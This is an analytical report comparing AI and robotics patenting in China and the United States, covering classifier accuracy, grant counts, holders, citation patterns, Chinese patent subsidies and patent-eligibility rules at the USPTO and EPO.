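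Japan was still the largest manufacturer of robots when the study appeared, despite China's lead in patents. Chinese suppliers provided only 29% of the robots installed in China in 2019. Some of China's patents may have led to products later, since development takes time.

The choice of office also changes which companies appear to lead. In Abdulla's worldwide data, 54 of the 100 largest holders of granted robot patents were Chinese organisations, 15 were Japanese, 10 were South Korean and 9 were German. *Beyond human*, a more recent list from the patent data company IFI Claims, covers the 50 robotics companies that patent most in the United States. Of these, 40% are incorporated in the United States, 24% in Japan, and 8% each in Germany and South Korea. If these are the top four countries, China has at most four companies on the list.

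The two lists count organisations rather than patents, so they do not give national shares. The first also includes universities, which hold many of its Chinese patents, while the second covers only companies. But much of the contrast probably arises, as with AI patents, because most Chinese robot inventions are never filed at the USPTO.

Takeovers also affect which country robot patents are counted under. IFI Claims reports that the South Korean group LG has taken a majority stake in Bear Robotics, a Silicon Valley maker of service robots, so a count by owner's country would move Bear's patents to South Korea.

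## Who holds AI patents in the United States and China, and how much influence they have

A national total counts a patent that nobody uses the same as one that a whole industry builds on. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares who holds the two countries' AI patents, how investors react when companies receive them, and which patents later inventors cite. Companies hold nearly all the American patents, while universities and state-owned enterprises hold many of the Chinese ones. American patents also receive far more citations, and excluding citations from a patent's home country widens the gap.

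### How the classifier was trained and tested

Fang and colleagues started with patents that the USPTO had labelled as AI or not AI in eight fields, such as machine learning, speech, computer vision and planning. They used 80% of these to train PatentSBERTa, a language model built for patent text, to recognise AI patents from their abstracts and claims, and tested it on the other 20%. They dropped one field, evolutionary computation, because it had so few examples that the model found none of the six in the test. A patent counts as AI if the model assigns it to at least one of the remaining seven fields.

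On the test patents, the model had a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 91.3%. The study gives the USPTO's method a precision of 40.5% and a recall of 37.5%. SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a summary of the study, concludes that the USPTO's method finds fewer than four in ten AI patents.

The two pairs of figures almost certainly come from different tests. The USPTO's scores are exactly what its method would get on a set of 368 patents, 40 of them about AI, if it found 15 of the 40 and wrongly classed 22 others as AI. Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025) report in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* that the USPTO tested its original method on 368 documents that patent examiners had labelled by hand.

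The new model's test was easier. The USPTO chose AI examples that four classification systems all placed in the same field of AI, and non-AI examples with no close citation or family links to the AI ones. These groups are easier to tell apart than borderline patents. When the USPTO checked the labels, only about 92% were accurate.

The new model may still be better than the USPTO's old method. Patents that only the new model classifies as AI have closer citation links to undisputed AI patents than those that only the USPTO's method classifies as AI. But 97% is probably too high for patents in general. The USPTO has also replaced its original method. On patents where the USPTO's old and new versions disagreed, Pairolero and colleagues found that the new version had 68% precision and 79% recall, compared with 50% and 21% for the old one.

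Wrong acceptances can add up across the seven fields, because a patent wrongly accepted in any one of them counts as AI. In 2014 the model classified only 3% of all Chinese patents as AI, so it cannot have wrongly accepted many more than 3% of the non-AI ones. At that rate, wrong acceptances would make up at most about 12% of China's AI total for 2023.

### Checking the model on Chinese patents

All the labelled examples are American. The same model can process the Chinese records because they include English abstracts and claims. But Fang and colleagues had no labelled Chinese patents on which to measure precision and recall, so they made two indirect checks instead.

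The first check compares US AI patents' share of the citations made by a group of Chinese patents with their share of the patents that the group could cite. If US AI patents receive 40% of the citations but make up 10% of the citable patents, the ratio is 4. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference. In every field, the ratio was higher for Chinese patents that the model labelled as AI than for other Chinese patents, and it was several times higher in speech, machine learning and natural language processing.

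The second check compares vocabulary, giving extra weight to words that are rare in US patents outside AI. Chinese AI patents again resemble American ones, but this is weaker evidence because the model selected the patents by their text, which makes a similar vocabulary almost inevitable.

These checks are good evidence that the selected Chinese patents are mostly about AI, but they don't measure the error rate. If China had 1,000 AI patents, and the model found 600 of them and wrongly added 100 others, the total would be 30% too low. The 700 selected patents would still cite US AI patents far more than China's other patents do. The recall of 91.3% therefore applies only to the American test patents.

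### Grants in 2023

By this method, the CNIPA granted 183,302 AI patents in 2023, 3.8 times the USPTO's 48,197. China has led in yearly grants since 2020. The totals for 2010 to 2023 are almost equal, at 651,629 for China and 659,504 for the United States, because the USPTO granted many more in the early years.

These figures are counted by patent office, so the US figure includes foreign applicants such as Canon, Samsung, Sony, Fujitsu and Toshiba, all among the ten largest holders of USPTO AI patents. The figures also count related patents separately instead of grouping them into families, which favours the United States.

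The American total for 2023 also looks incomplete. The study includes 227,499 US patents of all kinds for that year, but the USPTO's official total is more than 310,000, even without design patents. The study's Chinese total of 895,488 is much closer to the official figure of about 921,000. If AI is as common among the missing patents as among the rest, the USPTO granted about 66,000 AI patents, and China's lead was a little under three to one. Missing records may also explain part of the study's reported fall in US patenting since 2020.

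### AI's share of all patents

AI accounted for 20.5% of the patents China's office granted in 2023 and 21.2% of those the US office granted, according to Fang and colleagues. *Owning the Intelligence* gives much lower shares, 2% for China and 9% for the United States, and concludes that China does not specialise in AI. The table shows the figures behind both results.

| | Fang and colleagues | *Owning the Intelligence* |
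|---|---|---|
| Years of grant | 2023 | 2010–2023 |
| Counted by | Office | Applicant |
| China: AI patents | 183,302 | 220,463 |
| China: all patents | 895,488 | 14,653,708 |
| China: AI share | 20.5% | 1.5% |
| United States: AI patents | 48,197 | 80,371 |
| United States: all patents | 227,499 | 933,528 |
| United States: AI share | 21.2% | 8.6% |

The 14.7 million Chinese patents cannot all be ordinary examined patents. Fang and colleagues' data contain only 5.4 million examined patents for 2010–2023, including those granted to foreigners. The larger figure probably includes utility models. The Chinese office granted about two million of those in 2023 alone.

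The American total in *Owning the Intelligence* seems too small. Fang and colleagues' figures imply that the USPTO granted about four million patents from 2010 to 2023. Roughly half of USPTO applications come from abroad, so American applicants should have about two million patents, more than twice the 933,528 in the table. Missing applicant records and the merging of patents into families could explain part of the difference.

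About one in ten applications in China comes from abroad, which suggests about 4.9 million ordinary patents for Chinese applicants. With that figure and two million for the United States, the totals in *Owning the Intelligence* give AI shares of about 4.5% for China and 4% for the United States. On these rough estimates, the nearly sixfold American lead disappears. In Fang and colleagues' yearly shares, the United States still leads over the whole period, averaging 16.2% against China's 9.4%. China's share was 3% in 2014, when the American share was already 15%, and caught up only late in the period.

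The rest of the disagreement comes mainly from the definition of AI. Pairolero and colleagues describe the USPTO's definition, which Fang and colleagues adopted, as broad enough to include older and more general technologies than deep learning. Planning and control alone covers about 14% of all patents in both countries. The study's examples from this field include a controller that cools a computer processor using fuzzy logic, a way of reasoning with degrees of truth. The 20–21% figure is therefore best understood as the share of patents with some AI-related content. The share that are mainly about AI is probably much lower.

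### Companies, universities and state-owned enterprises

The largest holders of AI patents from the two offices are very different kinds of organisation.

| Rank | USPTO | CNIPA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | IBM | Tencent |
| 2 | Microsoft | Baidu |
| 3 | Canon | Huawei |
| 4 | Google | State Grid |
| 5 | Samsung | Zhejiang University |
| 6 | Sony | Tsinghua University |
| 7 | Amazon | University of Electronic Science and Technology of China |
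| 8 | Intel | Beihang University |
| 9 | Fujitsu | Xidian University |
| 10 | Toshiba | Alibaba |

All ten holders on the USPTO list are companies. The Chinese list has five universities, four private companies and State Grid, the state-owned electricity network operator. The American ranking probably includes patents back to 1976, which would favour long-established electronics companies such as Canon and Toshiba. Foreign companies do appear in China's rankings for individual fields. Microsoft, IBM and Google, for example, are in its top ten for natural language processing.

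*Owning the Intelligence* lists six Chinese universities among the world's 20 largest AI patent applicants, led by Zhejiang University with 2,725 patents, and no American universities. Worldwide, universities and other educational bodies overtook manufacturers in yearly AI patents in 2021.

AI patents are highly concentrated in both countries. The top 1% of holders had just over half of the AI patents granted by the USPTO in the mid-2010s, and the share held by the top 1% has risen in China too. The share of the ten largest holders has recently fallen in both countries, as more organisations have built up large collections.

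In Fang and colleagues' data, AI patenting is more geographically concentrated in China than in the United States, though it is spreading faster in China. The share of Chinese AI patents from outside the ten cities that led at the start has risen from about 13% to about 26%, but the equivalent US share is nearly 50%. In a shorter article about the study, they nevertheless describe Chinese AI innovation as more geographically diffuse than American innovation. The comparison is imperfect because the study uses cities and their surrounding counties for China and commuting areas for the United States, and picks the leading places from different decades.

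### Why "individuals" make up half of the applicants

Guidetti and colleagues also give a breakdown of AI patent families by type of applicant.

| Type | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 49.20% | 24.34% |
| Universities | 2.10% | 22.66% |
| Individuals | 47.62% | 50.48% |
| Government, non-profit bodies, hospitals and mixed types | 1.04% | 2.50% |

*Owning the Intelligence* reports that organisations with a known industry hold 91% of the AI patents that have an identified applicant, so independent inventors are very unlikely to hold half of all AI patents.

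American law explains part of the problem. Until September 2012, inventors in the United States normally had to apply in their own names, even if their employer would own the patent, so older records can list a company's employees as the applicants. The rule does not explain the Chinese figure, because Chinese companies and universities could already apply in their own names.

The table may instead count inventors alongside applicants. The dataset contains names and sectors for both. If the table counts each family once under its company or university and once under its inventors, individuals will make up about half of the total in any country, as they do here. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because the study does not define the category.

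Excluding individuals, universities account for about 46% of the Chinese patent families and 4% of the American ones. The Chinese figure looks high compared with *Owning the Intelligence*, which lists 75,658 patents held by educational bodies worldwide. Even if all of these were Chinese, they would make up only 34% of China's total. The exact share is uncertain because the two datasets cover different years and *Owning the Intelligence* lists no industry for some applicants. These problems are much too small to explain the difference between China and the United States.

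### Turning share prices into patent values

Subsidies may encourage patents with little commercial value, so Fang and colleagues also looked at how investors respond when companies receive patents. They used a method that the economist Leonid Kogan and three colleagues published in 2017.

Suppose a company is worth $10 billion, and its shares rise by 0.5% in the days after it receives a patent, while the market rises by 0.3%. The extra 0.2% is worth $20 million. Share prices move for many reasons, so the method attributes only a small part of this gain to the patent. It estimates that part from how much more share prices vary around grants than at other times. If that part is $1 million and the company received two patents that day, each is valued at $500,000. The method then raises these values, because investors knew that the patents might be granted and had already priced in some of the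 benefit.

On this measure, AI patents in all seven fields are worth more on average than other patents in both countries. The difference is largest for machine learning, planning and natural language processing in the United States, and for natural language processing, knowledge processing and vision in China. Both AI and non-AI patents have higher average values in the United States, which Fang and colleagues attribute to its larger stock market.

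This somewhat supports the view that Chinese AI patents have commercial value, but company size could account for part of the premium. A 0.01% rise in share price adds $100 million to the value of a $1 trillion company, but only $100,000 to that of a $1 billion company. The study compares average values without adjusting for who holds the patents. If the largest companies hold a higher share of AI patents than of other patents, AI patents will look more valuable even if investors react to both in the same way. Comparing AI and non-AI patents within the same company would remove much of this problem.

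The method also assumes that a patent never reduces a company's value, so it gives every patent a positive value. The positive values it finds for Chinese patents are therefore not evidence that those patents are valuable. Only the difference between AI and other patents is informative, and even that does not show that a patent is technically useful, because share prices would also rise if a patent brought the company a subsidy.

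It is unclear which event the Chinese values measure, because the study's text refers to the date of grant but the note to its chart refers to publication, which can come years earlier. The study also does not specify whether the Chinese sample includes companies listed only in Hong Kong or New York, such as Tencent, which holds more AI patents from the CNIPA than anyone else.

The method cannot value patents held by organisations without listed shares. This excludes universities, Huawei and the parent company of State Grid, which together fill seven of the top ten places in China. But SCCEI reports that the premium includes patents held by universities and state-owned enterprises, and the study's conclusion contains a similar claim. Some state-owned enterprises do have listed shares, but the published values are not split by type of owner. Universities have no share price, so the method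 cannot support the claim about their patents.

### Whether companies build on university patents

Fang and colleagues used citations to assess the patents of holders without shares. If private companies cite the patents of universities and state-owned enterprises, those patents probably contain something useful.

The measure divides the share of a group's citations that goes to each type of holder by that type's share of all patents, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Equal numbers across a row would mean that the citing group has no preference.

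| Citing AI patents | Universities and institutes | Private companies | State-owned enterprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, private companies | 0.212 | 0.467 | 0.321 |
| China, universities and institutes | 0.596 | 0.171 | 0.233 |
| United States, companies | 0.475 | 0.525 | – |
| United States, universities and institutes | 0.898 | 0.102 | – |

The study concludes that Chinese private companies are more likely to cite patents from the state sector (0.212 + 0.321 = 0.533) than from other private companies (0.467). SCCEI repeats this as evidence that state-sector patents are useful.

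The sum is misleading because it compares two groups combined with one. If private companies had no preference, each of the three groups would score 0.333, and the two state-sector groups together would score 0.667. The actual sum is 0.533, so private companies cite state-sector patents less than they would with no preference. A private company is about 2.2 times as likely to cite a given patent held by another private company as one held by a university.

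American companies, by contrast, cite university patents almost as readily as company patents, with scores of 0.475 and 0.525. This contradicts the study's conclusion that American universities are isolated from industry while Chinese ones are closely tied to it. One possible reason is that American universities patent fewer inventions and choose them more carefully.

The score of 0.898 does not show that universities are isolated either. If they hold 4% of US AI patents, as the table by applicant type suggests, this score means that only about 27% of their citations go to other universities and the other 73% go to companies. The score is high because 27% is far more than a group with 4% of the patents would get by chance.

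Private companies do cite Chinese university patents, so these patents may still be useful, but the figures do not show that companies prefer them.

### Citations between countries

*Owning the Intelligence* counts how often later patents on any subject cite AI patents granted in 2010–2023. American patents received 46.8% of these citations and Chinese patents 26.6%, although China had 2.7 times as many patents. The table combines the study's citation figures with its applicant totals. For the EU, citations between member states count as home citations.

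| Applicants in | Share of all citations | Citations per patent | From home | Foreign citations | Foreign citations per patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 46.8% | 14.3 | 66% | 388,655 | 4.8 |
| China | 26.6% | 3.0 | 91% | 60,585 | 0.3 |
| Japan | 8.7% | 5.8 | 36% | 135,272 | 3.7 |
| European Union | 5.5% | 7.9 | 15% | 114,881 | 6.7 |
| South Korea | 5.1% | 3.3 | 39% | 77,101 | 2.0 |

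Removing home citations moves China from second place to fifth. The EU has the most foreign citations per patent, ahead of the United States, although it has far fewer patents. Part of its advantage is that when a region produces few patents, more of the patents that could cite its work are foreign. The same effect works against China, because its inventors produce a large share of all the patents that could cite Chinese work, and those citations are excluded.

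### Patent age

Chinese patents are newer, so they have had less time to collect citations. In Fang and colleagues' data, China granted 28% of its 2010–2023 AI patents in 2023 alone, compared with 7% for the United States. This must explain some of the gap in citations per patent. But age is a poor explanation for why 91% of citations to Chinese patents come from within China, because a new patent has had little time to collect citations from any country.

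*Owning the Intelligence* accounts for patents' different ages by estimating how long they wait for their first citation. Suppose that 20 of 100 patents are cited in their first year, and another 40 are uncited but have only one year of data. If 10 of the remaining 40 receive their first citation in the second year, the estimated share still uncited after two years is 80% × 75%, or 60%. Simply counting the uncited patents would give 70%, because it assumes that none of the 40 newest patents would be cited in their second year.

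About 15% of American patents remain uncited, compared with 37% of Chinese and 40% of South Korean ones. The study gives no exact figures for Japan and the EU, but their shares are similar and fall between the American and Chinese ones. European patents receive their first citation sooner than Japanese ones.

The percentages seem to come from the point where the estimated curves flatten, so they would already account for differences in age. For the first two years, Chinese patents gain first citations at about the same pace as Japanese and European ones, then fall behind. The later part of the curve is based only on older patents. It shows that many Chinese patents from the early and mid-2010s were never cited, but the large number granted since 2020 could turn out differently.

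### Office practice and language

American rules require applicants to disclose any earlier work they know of that could affect whether their invention qualifies for a patent. Other offices rely more on the examiner's own search, so American patents tend to cite more references. This raises the citation counts of the work American applicants and examiners cite most, usually other American patents.

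Counting only citations from Japan, the EU and South Korea reduces this problem by removing home citations from both countries. Patents from these places cite American AI patents 144,751 times and Chinese ones 17,221 times. The American lead is still very large, at an average of 1.8 citations per American patent and 0.08 per Chinese patent, or about 23 to one. This count can still favor American patents, because many Japanese, European and South Korean inventions are also filed in the United States, where American references are more likely.

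Language may also favour American patents. *Owning the Intelligence* reports about 56% more citations between countries that share an official language, after allowing for distance, the size of the two economies, their numbers of AI patents and the similarity of their technologies. This effect is far too small to explain a ratio of 23 to one, although a patent published only in Chinese may be harder to find than the average suggests. The same statistical model shows no additional citations between pairs of EU members.

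China and the United States work on fairly similar kinds of AI. The study compares the technical classes of their patents on a scale from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for identical shares in every class. The two countries score 0.78, while the average for all pairs of countries is 0.34.

Fang and colleagues use citations to measure how strongly each country relies on the other's patents, adjusting for the number available to cite. By this measure, Chinese AI patents cite American patents more than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents cite Chinese patents less than other American patents do. Cross-border citation has still grown in both directions since about 2005, so it gives no sign that inventors in the two countries are becoming more isolated from each other. A citation is only indirect evidence of learning, because an examiner may add a reference that the inventor never read.

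## China's patent subsidies and targets, and their withdrawal

Chinese local governments paid applicants to patent for more than two decades, which is a common reason for doubting China's totals. The payments increased the number of patents, and some evidence suggests they lowered quality. But even the largest estimates of the increase are too small to explain China's lead in AI patents granted, and none of the causal studies measures the effect on AI patents separately. The CNIPA ordered an end to the payments by 2025, though other incentives to patent remain.

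### The incentives

Shanghai started the first local subsidy programme in 1999, and nearly every province had one by 2007. *Patent statistics* (Dang and Motohashi, 2015) examines how these programmes affected industrial firms. Some provinces refunded the filing fee, some the examination fee, and some paid a reward once the patent office granted the patent. Applicants kept the refunds even if examiners rejected the application.

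Governments also set numerical targets. The target in the national five-year plan for 2011–2015 was to raise the number of invention patents (the ordinary, examined kind) from 1.7 to 3.3 per 10,000 people. Locally, Beijing aimed for 80 patents per 10,000 people by 2020, and Guizhou, a poorer province, aimed for 2.5 (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, *Haste Makes Waste*, 2022). Ang, Jia and colleagues find that such targets, combined with political competition, led local governments to promote non-novel patents at the expense of novel ones.

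*Bureaucratic Bean Counting and Patent Subsidies* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes another incentive, InnoCom, a national programme that has cut corporate income tax by 40% for certified high-tech firms since 2008. To be certified, a firm needed 70 points out of 100, up to 30 of which came from the number of intellectual property rights it held. Six rights earned the top grade regardless of their quality, and having more than six earned no extra points. Rights a firm had bought counted the same as those it had developed itself.

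Patent numbers could also affect promotions and internal assessments in universities, hospitals and research institutes, so an academic could benefit from a patent that no company ever used. This incentive may help explain why Chinese universities hold so many AI patents, but the subsidy studies do not measure how many patents it added.

### What a patent cost and what it could earn

Dang and Motohashi give the typical costs of an invention patent in the period they studied.

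| Item | Cost (yuan) |
|---|---|
| Filing fee | 950 |
| Patent agent | about 3,000 |
| Examination fee | 2,500 |
| Registration fee | 255 |
| First annual fee | about 1,200 |
| Total | about 7,900 |

The reward for a granted patent ranged from 500 yuan in Hebei to 15,000 yuan in Tibet. In Zhejiang it was 3,000 yuan, according to Cao and colleagues, so a firm there still paid about 4,900 yuan of the cost and had little reason to patent an invention it considered worthless. In Tibet the reward exceeded the cost by about 7,100 yuan, so even a worthless patent was profitable if granted.

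The tax cut was worth far more. Certified firms in Beijing saved an average of 618,000 yuan a year, and officials reviewed their status every three years. A firm with five qualifying rights, whose score would reach 70 with a sixth, could spend 7,900 yuan on one more patent and save about 1.85 million yuan in tax over three years.

However, InnoCom gave firms no reason to go beyond six rights, so it cannot explain the thousands of AI patents that companies such as Tencent hold. Software copyrights also counted toward the six, so a software company could qualify with few patents or none. The firms certified in Beijing in 2008 had an average of 5.1 software copyrights and 3.5 patents.

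### Effects on patents in general

Dang and Motohashi matched patent records to survey data on 1,419 firms and used differences in subsidies between provinces and years to estimate the effect on patenting. In their manuscript, they estimate that by 2008 subsidies had raised a typical firm's applications by 23% and its grants by 26%, but in the published abstract they put the increase at more than 30%. These figures may be too high, because the manuscript's equations for patent numbers list no control for the year. Subsidies spread while patenting was rising across China, so the estimates could include growth that would have happened without subsidies.

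Dang and Motohashi also examine quality, using about 60,000 applications. Refunds of the filing fee made applications less likely to be granted, while rewards for grants made them more likely to be granted. They suggest that firms seeking rewards narrowed their claims to win approval. They measure narrowness by counting the nouns in a patent's main claim, since each extra detail limits what the patent covers.

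The evidence that patent claims were narrower where rewards were high is weak. The estimates imply only about 2% more nouns in those claims, and the result is significant only at the 10% level. The effect is clear for foreign-funded firms, but not for private or state-owned Chinese firms.

Long and Wang (2014), in *China's Patent Explosion and Its Quality Implications*, find much larger effects. Using data for 1985–2010, they compare the change in patenting after a province passed a law rewarding patent holders with the change over the same period in provinces that had no such law. The laws added 1.7 applications and 1.2 grants a year per 10,000 people. The averages without such laws were 1.0 and 0.8, so both more than doubled.

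Patent quality seems to have fallen. The share of patents that owners kept for more than three years dropped by 4.4 percentage points, from about 42%. In a separate analysis, invention patents filed after the law were about 30% more likely to lapse in any given year. Firms also withdrew more of their applications.

The size of these effects is open to doubt because Guangdong, Shanghai and Beijing were among the provinces with such laws, and patenting might have grown rapidly there anyway. Long and Wang acknowledge this problem, but they see no clear pattern to which provinces passed laws.

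By 2007 only seven provinces had a law of the kind Long and Wang count, but many of the comparison provinces also subsidised patents. Dang and Motohashi list programmes in Jiangsu and Zhejiang, among others. About three quarters of the domestic applications were for designs and utility models, which the Chinese office approved almost automatically.

Wu, Lin and Wu reach a different conclusion in *China's Patent Subsidy Policy and its Impacts on Invention and Patent Quality*, using provincial data on invention patents for 1995–2010. They find that subsidies improved patents' technological quality but had no significant effect on their economic quality. The estimated effect of subsidies therefore depends heavily on which patents a study includes and how it measures quality.

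The InnoCom study has the most convincing design, because the six-right threshold gave some firms in Beijing a much stronger incentive than others. Firms did not cluster at six rights in 2007, but many had exactly six in 2008. New patents per certified firm rose from about 1 to 2.4 that year, then declined. Renewal rates fell noticeably only among firms that had started with fewer than six rights.

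Some firms also bought patents to qualify for certification. Wei and colleagues find that uncertified firms that had sold more patents later obtained more low-quality patents. This is good evidence that rewarding firms for the number of patents they hold can produce patents of little value, although it comes from one city and mainly from firms near the threshold.

Cao and colleagues use an economic model to estimate that subsidies based on the number of patents together account for 42% of the growth in patenting and 73% of the fall in quality between the periods before and after 2008. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, including that firms must divide limited time between major and minor inventions.

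China IPR, a blog on Chinese intellectual property law, describes evidence that patents filed near the end of the year receive fewer citations, which is consistent with applicants rushing to meet annual targets.

### Could subsidies explain the lead in AI?

AI patents may respond differently from patents in general. AI made up only 3% of the patents China's patent office granted in 2014, so the older studies mostly describe other technologies. Their estimates still allow a rough check.

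According to Stanford's AI Index, China had about 98,000 AI patents granted in 2024, compared with about 16,000 for the United States. If subsidies raised the Chinese total by 30%, it would have been about 75,000 without them. If they raised it by as much as Long and Wang's estimate for grants implies, it would have been about 40,000, still two and a half times the American total. Subsidies would account for China's entire lead only if they had increased its total more than sixfold.

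National AI policy is another possible cause. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan cannot have started the rise in patents, because China overtook the United States in yearly AI grants that same year, mostly with patents filed earlier. It may have sped up later growth, but this is hard to test because the plan covered the whole country and AI patenting was growing worldwide.

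From 2019 the government also designated pilot zones for AI, starting with Beijing and Shanghai. Both cities were already centres of AI patenting, so a simple comparison with other cities would exaggerate the effect of the zones.

The evidence on state procurement is stronger, but it does not measure patents. Fang and colleagues cite a study by Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, which found that Chinese facial recognition companies developed more commercial software after winning police contracts that gave them access to large amounts of data. Fang and colleagues suggest that policy support may also have contributed to the rise in Chinese computer vision patents since 2022, but they do not test this.

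### The withdrawal

In January 2021 the CNIPA issued a notice on stricter control of patent applications, CNIPA's *国家知识产权局关于进一步严格规范专利申请行为的通知* (2021). It criticised local governments that "blindly pursue quantitative indicators", in the translation by CSET, and gave them new rules:

- They had to end all payments for filing by June 2021.
- They could still support granted invention patents, but only up to half of the official fees, and had to end this support by 2025.
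- They could no longer set binding targets for the number of applications or impose quotas on companies.

In the example above, the official fees for obtaining the patent total 3,705 yuan, so an applicant could receive at most about 1,850 yuan. The remaining cost was about 6,000 yuan, so the applicant could no longer make a direct profit on the patent. Xinhua's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (2022) reports that local governments then had to reduce support by at least 25 percentage points a year.

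Not every city complied at once. According to the National Law Review, Sanya introduced payments in December 2021 of up to 5,000 yuan for a domestic invention patent and up to 50,000 yuan for a foreign one. When a city pays much of the cost of a foreign patent, the filing is a less reliable sign that the owner values the invention.

The CNIPA also acted against "abnormal" applications, which are not meant to protect an innovation. These include applications far beyond the applicant's research capacity and designs that use a complex structure for a simple function. Applicants who file them can lose fee discounts and may have to repay subsidies, and the CNIPA excludes the applications from its statistics. China IPR's *CNIPA’s Notice on Cancelling Patent Subsidies* (2021) adds that China's revised patent law requires applicants to act in good faith.

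Universities have tightened their own procedures. Guangdong University of Finance and Economics' *关于规范专利申请行为的通知* (2025) requires staff to get approval from both their department and the research office before filing a patent application. Its list of abnormal applications includes inventions that a computer has generated at random.

China kept numerical targets for patents. The national five-year plan for 2021–2025 set a target of 12 "high-value" invention patents per 10,000 people. A patent can qualify if, for example, it has a foreign counterpart, has stayed in force for more than ten years or belongs to a strategic emerging industry. AI falls within one of these industries, so an AI patent can qualify on its subject alone. Local officials therefore still have a reason to encourage AI patents.

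Some of the other incentives also outlasted the notice. CCTV's *497万、8.4万、11.6万……专利审查从“统一节奏”向“精准供给”转变* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the CNIPA was still working with universities, hospitals and companies to change internal rules based on patent counts. Official policy now prohibits using these counts directly as the main condition for promotion or for certifying firms.

Shanghai Intellectual Property Administration's *上海市知识产权专项资金管理办法* (2025) still provides money for creating, using and protecting intellectual property, mainly in priority industries. The reform therefore targeted payments for individual patents and did not end public support for patenting.

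### AI filings since 2021

Patent applications across all fields kept growing after the filing payments ended, but more slowly. Li's *China leads global patent race* gives 1.59 million applications for 2021, and WIPO's figures imply about 1.85 million at China's office in 2024, or growth of about 5% a year. Growth averaged 15.9% a year from 1985 to 2020, though from a much smaller base.

Generative AI patenting grew much faster. In WIPO's data, the number of newly published patent families with inventors in China rose by 64% a year between 2023 and 2025. Applicants filed applications for most of these inventions after June 2021, so the growth did not depend on payments for filing. The world total rose at the same rate and the American total by 92% a year, which suggests the main cause was the worldwide boom in generative AI rather than anything specific to China.

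Counts of granted patents do not show the reform's effect well, because many patents granted in 2024 came from applications filed before it. It is also too early to judge the end of payments for grants, because the annual counts for 2025 include few applications filed that year.

### Low-quality volume or useful public research?

The German economic research institute ZEW (2020) argues that subsidies led applicants to file too many low-quality patents. Fang and colleagues argue instead that private companies build on the AI patents of universities and state-owned enterprises.

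Their citation scores support this more for state-owned enterprises than for universities. Private companies cite universities' AI patents much less than they would if they had no preference. The score for state-owned enterprises is also higher in AI (0.321) than in other fields (0.287).

*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) links patents to the scientific papers behind them. Across a group of critical technologies, China's share of this science exceeded the American share in 2025, though China remained behind in some fields, such as biotechnology. The result holds when the analysis leaves out low-impact journals. This is evidence that Chinese research contributes to real inventions, but it is of little help in judging patents with no link to a paper, which may include many of the weakest.

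Both views may be partly right. Asia Global Institute's *China's Innovation Drive* (2026) quotes the political economist Yuen Yuen Ang, who describes a "spray and pray" approach with enormous output and a high failure rate. She says the policy's success depends less on efficiency than on whether it produces a few real champions. China could then have some very valuable AI patents even if their average quality is low.

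If AI patenting keeps growing now that the payments have ended, many applicants must be willing to bear the cost themselves. That growth would not prove the patents are useful, because tax status, promotion rules and targets for high-value patents may still reward applicants for getting them. If patenting falls, earlier patents were not necessarily worthless, since some small firms may have needed the payments to protect genuine inventions.

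Renewals would better test whether the payments encouraged worthless patents, because the annual fee rises from about 1,200 to 8,000 yuan over a patent's life. If they did, owners should keep AI patents filed after 2021 longer than earlier ones, especially in provinces that had paid the most. *建立财政资助科研项目形成专利的声明制度实施方案* (2024), an official plan, requires applicants to declare public research funding, which could allow a similar comparison between publicly funded patents and others.

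## What each patent office allows, and when firms choose not to patent

Subsidies lower the price of a patent, but an AI invention must still be of a kind that patent law protects. All four offices refuse patents on pure mathematics, and a neural network consists largely of mathematics. The offices differ in what else an application must contain to qualify. These differences decide some applications but are far too small to explain the gaps between national totals. Firms' decisions to keep inventions secret are a bigger problem for anyone who uses patents to measure AI capability.

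### A training method that saves memory

Suppose a company finds a way to remove unneeded connections from a neural network during training. The finished network needs half the memory and is just as accurate.

In the United States, an invention has to satisfy Section 101 of the Patent Act, which courts interpret as excluding abstract ideas. In *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court held that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. USPTO examiners therefore check whether a claim contains an abstract idea, such as a mathematical concept. If it does, they check whether the claim as a whole puts the idea to practical use, for example by improving how a computer works. A claim that fails this test can still qualify if it adds something inventive to the idea.

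The closest precedent is *Ex parte Desjardins*, a USPTO appeal decision of September 2025. Lando & Anastasi's *USPTO Reaffirms Patent Eligibility For AI Innovations* (2025) attributes the application to Google's DeepMind. The application describes a method for training one model on a series of tasks without losing what the model learned earlier. The appeal panel agreed that the claims contained mathematics but found them eligible because the application described improvements to the model itself, including lower storage needs. *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025) added the decision to the examiners' manual, effective 5 December 2025.

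Under the revised manual, the application must describe the invention in enough detail for a specialist to recognise the improvement, and the claim must include the steps that produce it. The company should therefore set out how its method chooses which connections to remove, and not just claim "training a smaller network". Its main obstacle may then be obviousness, since engineers already know many ways to shrink a network. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Eyes on AI* notes that the panel left an obviousness rejection in place for DeepMind too.

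At the EPO, Article 52 of the European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods and computer programs, but only "as such". A claim to a method that uses a computer avoids this exclusion, according to the EPO's *3.3.1 Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. The harder test is whether the invention is obvious. To judge this, the examiner uses the COMVIK approach, named after a 2002 appeal case, and counts only the features that contribute to solving a technical problem. The EPO's highest appeal board applied this approach to computer simulations in decision G 1/19 (2021).

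The EPO's *3.3 Mathematical methods*, from the 2025 edition of its examination guidelines, describes two ways mathematics can count toward patentability. It can serve a specific technical purpose, such as controlling an X-ray machine or detecting people in an image. Or it can be designed to exploit the hardware it runs on, for example by giving the data-heavy steps of training to a graphics processor and the preparatory steps to an ordinary one. Being more efficient than earlier algorithms is not enough by itself.

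Mitsubishi Electric lost a case on this point in 2022. Its neural network had fewer connections than a standard one and needed less storage. According to the EPO's abstract of decision T 0702/20, the appeal board accepted this but found no technical effect in the saving alone, because the smaller network would not learn in the same way. Google lost a similar case in 2024 over training a small model to replace a large one. Bardehle Pagenberg's *Training distilled machine learning models non technical* reports that the board did not believe that any smaller model could match the larger one's accuracy, and that Google's application contained no evidence on the point.

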